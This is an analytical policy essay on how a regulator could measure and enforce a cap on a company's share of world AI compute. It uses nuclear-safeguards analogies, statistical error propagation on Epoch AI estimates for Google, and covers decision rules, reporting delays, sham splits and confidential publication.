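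The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also decides in advance what its inspectors should be able to detect. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists four goals: the "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the time allowed to detect its loss, the chance of detecting it, and the chance of a false alarm. In 1977, an advisory group proposed values for them as provisional guidelines. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough for a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

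Large plants make that goal hard to meet. If a plant handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts have a standard error of 1%, that error is 50 kg, or about six significant quantities. Marvin Miller of MIT argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

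A share cap has no fixed significant quantity. The amount that matters is whatever would take a company over its limit:

hidden compute needed = *c* × *R* ÷ (1 − *c*) − *X*

Here *c* is the cap, *X* is the company's known compute and *R* is everyone else's. Suppose the cap is 25% and the known world total is 20 million H100e. A company with 23% of that total would need about 530,000 hidden H100e to exceed the cap, while a company with 10% would need 4 million, so inspectors should spend most of their time on the first company.

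The comparison with nuclear accounting fails in three ways. Nuclear inspectors can check each plant's accounts without knowing how much plutonium the rest of the world has, whereas measuring an actor's share of compute requires a world total. Inspectors also worry mainly about missing material, so a dishonest operator would overstate its remaining stock, while a company close to a cap would understate its compute. Counting chips also does not show who rents them.

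Compute also grows much faster than nuclear stocks. The IAEA's accounts usually cover a year, with inspections in between to catch sudden diversions (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2017). At the recent growth rate, most of the world's compute at the end of a yearly account would have been added since the opening count, compared with about 21% for a quarterly account.

### Two estimates of one fleet

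Until registries exist, a regulator will often have two rough estimates of the same holding. If their errors are independent, it can combine them by giving more weight to the more precise one. For example, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 from power and from spending. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared relative error gives about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.4 million to 2.1 million, compared with 1.25 million to 2.19 million from power alone.

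Combining estimates makes sense only when they plausibly measure the same thing. Anthropic's power capacity and cloud bill imply very different fleets, and averaging the two estimates would hide that disagreement. The regulator should first find out whether the two figures cover the same chips, dates and prices.

### How errors pass into a share

A company's share is *s* = *X* ÷ (*X* + *R*). If the estimates of *X* and *R* are off by small amounts d*X* and d*R*, calculus gives the resulting error in the share:

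d*s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × (d*X*/*X* − d*R*/*R*)

A 10% error in *X* changes the share by less than 10%, because *X* is also part of the world total. If the errors in *X* and *R* are independent, their squares add:

standard error of *s* ≈ *s*(1 − *s*) × √(*x*² + *r*²)

Here *x* and *r* are the relative standard errors of *X* and *R*. Small shares have small errors in percentage points. If the square root is 12.6%, the standard error is 0.6 points for a 5% share and 2.4 points for a 25% share.

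Google's owned compute at the end of 2025 makes a good test against a hypothetical 25% cap:

1. **Google's compute.** Epoch AI estimates 4.98 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 4.25 million to 5.85 million. Such an interval is 3.29 standard errors wide. The natural logarithm of 5.85 ÷ 4.25 is 0.32, and dividing by 3.29 gives a relative standard error of 9.7%.
2. **Everyone else's.** This is about 15 million H100e. Its standard error of 8% is an assumption, since Epoch AI does not appear to publish one. Together with Google's error, it implies a world total between about 18 million and 22 million, which fits the rough range from the chip designers' figures.
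3. **The combined error.** √(9.7² + 8²) = 12.6%.
4. **The share.** 4.98 ÷ 19.98 = 24.9%, with a standard error of 0.249 × 0.751 × 12.6% = 2.35 percentage points.
5. **The interval.** 24.9% plus or minus 1.645 × 2.35 points is about 21% to 29%.

On these assumptions, there is a 49% chance that Google held more than 25%, so the evidence is not enough to tell whether it did. Another 20,000 H100e, or about 8,000 of the GPUs used in GB200 cabinets, would have raised the central estimate to 25%.

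### Errors that move together

If the same mistake affects both *X* and *R*, the square root becomes √(*x*² + *r*² − 2ρ*xr*), where ρ is the correlation between their relative errors. An error in Nvidia's total sales, for example, shifts both in the same direction and partly cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval for Google's share narrows to about 22% to 28%.

If Epoch AI instead assigned some of Microsoft's chips to Google, *X* would be too high and *R* too low. With a correlation of −0.5, the interval widens to about 20% to 30%.

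Shared errors also affect the estimate of Google's own holdings, which consist of TPUs and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI treats the errors in the two as independent but says they could be correlated in either direction. Misjudging Google's overall spending would push both errors the same way, but they would go in opposite directions if Google bought fewer Nvidia chips because it had more TPUs. Google's 9.7% standard error would rise to about 12.7% if the errors always moved together and fall to about 5% if they always moved in opposite directions. A regulator should state which case it assumes before it calculates a share.

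### Three rules for a ruling

A regulator could act on the median and find a breach whenever the measured share exceeds 25%. It could instead find a breach only when one is at least 95% likely, which requires a measured share above 28.9% if the standard error is 2.35 points. Or it could put the burden of proof on the company and find a breach unless compliance is at least 95% likely, in which case the company's measured share must be below 21.1% with the same standard error.

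The table compares a compliant company, whose true share is 23%, with one in breach, whose true share is 27%. It assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the regulator has no other evidence. "Registry-grade" means a standard error of 2% for both the company's compute and everyone else's, which reduces the standard error of the share to 0.53 percentage points.

| Evidence | Rule | Breach found above | False alarm at 23% | Missed breach at 27% |
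|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimates | Median | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Current estimates | Breach 95% likely | 28.9% | 0.6% | 79% |
| Current estimates | Burden on company | 21.1% | 79% | 0.6% |
| Registry-grade | Median | 25% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Registry-grade | Breach 95% likely | 25.9% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Registry-grade | Burden on company | 24.1% | 2% | under 0.1% |

With current estimates, changing the rule mostly reduces either missed breaches or false findings of breach while increasing the other. Registry-grade evidence nearly eliminates both errors at this distance from the cap, but cases closer to the cap remain difficult. Even with that evidence, at a true share of 25.5%, the median rule would miss 17% of breaches and the 95% rule would miss 76%.

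Repeated tests produce more false alarms. If the errors were independent from one quarter to the next, a company with a true share of 23% would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm a year under the median rule, and about a 2.5% chance under the 95% rule.

Putting the burden of proof on the company gives it a good reason to disclose its records. The verification literature also tends to resolve doubts against the inspected party. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would assume that chips run efficiently, so that a declared workload accounts for fewer hours of chip use and leaves more hours for the operator to explain.

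However, the burden is unfair when the company cannot get the evidence. Even if Google proved exactly how many chips it owned, the 8% error in the estimate of everyone else's compute would mean its share could be anywhere from about 22% to 27%, so it could not clear itself without its rivals' records.

A fairer rule would make each side bear the uncertainty it can reduce. The regulator would use the top of the interval for Google's compute, 5.85 million H100e, because Google could disclose the true figure. It would also use the top of the interval for everyone else's, about 17.1 million, because measuring the rest of the world's compute is the regulator's job. Google's share would then be 25.5%, which is a breach. If Google proved that it owned 4.98 million, its share would fall to 22.5% and it would no longer be in breach.

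The consequences could also depend on the strength of the evidence. With current estimates, a measured share above 21% might justify an audit, and one above 25% might justify a pause in purchases. A forced sale is hard to reverse, so it should require at least the 95% standard.

### Reports that arrive late

A fleet that quadruples in a year doubles in six months. Suppose a company reported 4 million H100e out of a world total of 20 million, and the regulator reads the report six months later. The company now has 8 million. If the world total has grown at 2.6-fold a year, it is about 32 million, so the company's share has risen from 20% to 25%. In general:

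share now = reported share × (*a* ÷ *g*)^*d*

Here *a* is the company's yearly growth factor, *g* is the world's and *d* is the delay in years. To stop this company at 25%, a regulator with a six-month delay would have to act when the reported share reached 20%. With a one-month delay, it could wait until the reported share reached 24%.

An actor's share usually grows more slowly than the compute it owns, because its rivals are buying too. Google's owned compute grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e in 2025, but its share rose only from about 20% to 25%.

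Late reports can badly distort a registry's record of each company's share. At 2.6-fold yearly growth, about 38% of the world's compute is less than six months old. If some companies report promptly and others take six months, the prompt ones will appear to have larger shares than they really have.

### Averages, reporting dates and split companies

A company's stock of chips includes everything it bought earlier, so errors in its estimated share carry over from one quarter to the next. If Epoch AI has the price of an old TPU wrong, the mistake stays in every later estimate. Averaging over four quarters would cut the standard error of Google's share from 2.35 points to about 1.2 if each quarter's error were independent, but only to about 1.9 if half of the error variance carried over.

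Averages also lag behind a rising share. A company with shares of 20%, 22%, 24% and 26% in successive quarters averages 23%, although it is already over a 25% cap. A long average is therefore better for deciding on penalties than for deciding when to stop purchases.

To stop companies from timing purchases around the reporting date, the regulator could wait until the quarter ends, pick several days from it at random, and use a registry's dated transfers to calculate shares on those days. It should look at the highest daily share as well as the average, because a company that exceeds the cap by three percentage points for one month adds only one point to its quarterly average. If a company sells chips just before a day that might be checked and buys them back soon after, the regulator could treat the sale as a loan and keep counting the chips as the seller's.

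Better measurement does not help with **split companies**. If a company with 30% of the world's compute divides into two with 15% each, both fall well below a 25% cap. The group rule covers this case when the common owner is on record. Otherwise, the regulator has to show that the two companies act together, perhaps because they share managers, guarantee each other's loans or lend each other chips.

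The regulator needs that evidence before it adds the companies' shares together. Otherwise it could pair almost any large company with another and put them over the cap. After a genuine breakup, the regulator should eventually count the two companies separately, but it could keep adding their shares together for a transition period, such as two years, to make a sham split less attractive.

### Who could hold the data

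For a national cap, a measurement office separate from the export-control agency could combine the records and calculate each actor's share. The agency is the obvious candidate for this job because it already has license records and enforcement powers, but the same officials would then choose the assumptions and impose the penalty. In Google's case, a small change in the assumed price of a TPU could decide the ruling. The separate office could publish its method before it sees the quarter's data and have a second team repeat the calculation. The enforcement agency would receive only the result and its margin of error.

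A statistical agency would be good at this work, but Congress might first have to create an exception to confidentiality laws, like the exception that covers the Energy Information Administration's survey. Congress could instead give the job to a new office.

An international cap would need a body that rival governments trust. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest modeling it on the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and having it coordinate declarations, inspections and reporting. Aarne and Petrie propose a related scheme to oversee chip production, in which member states would staff or monitor the body and each major bloc would have representatives at the factories. They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and probably report them to the body, as those agencies already do for nuclear weapons technology.

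Each government would still have to believe that the others were enforcing the rules at home. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check this. An international body could check samples of each country's records and chips.

### What to publish

Publishing exact shares would reveal companies' purchases. If the measurement office reported that a company had 20% of 40 million H100e one quarter and 21% of 46 million the next, anyone could work out that its fleet had grown by 1.66 million H100e. The office could instead publish a rounded world total and put each company in a broad band, such as "below 20%" or "20% to 25%". Companies would seldom change bands, so rivals would learn little about individual purchases.

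The public could still check the method if the office released its table of chip ratings, its assumptions about correlated errors, its computer code, and invented data to test them with. Each company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its declaration, a short code calculated from the file. If the company first added random characters to the file, the fingerprint would reveal nothing about the file's contents but would expose any later change.

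To contest the ruling properly, a company accused of a breach would have to examine figures that its rivals consider secret. In competition cases, courts often let outside lawyers and experts see confidential documents on the condition that they do not share them with their client, and the same arrangement could work for a share cap. If the ruling stood, the regulator would have to publish the company's share and the margin of error, even though rivals could then estimate the size of its fleet fairly well.
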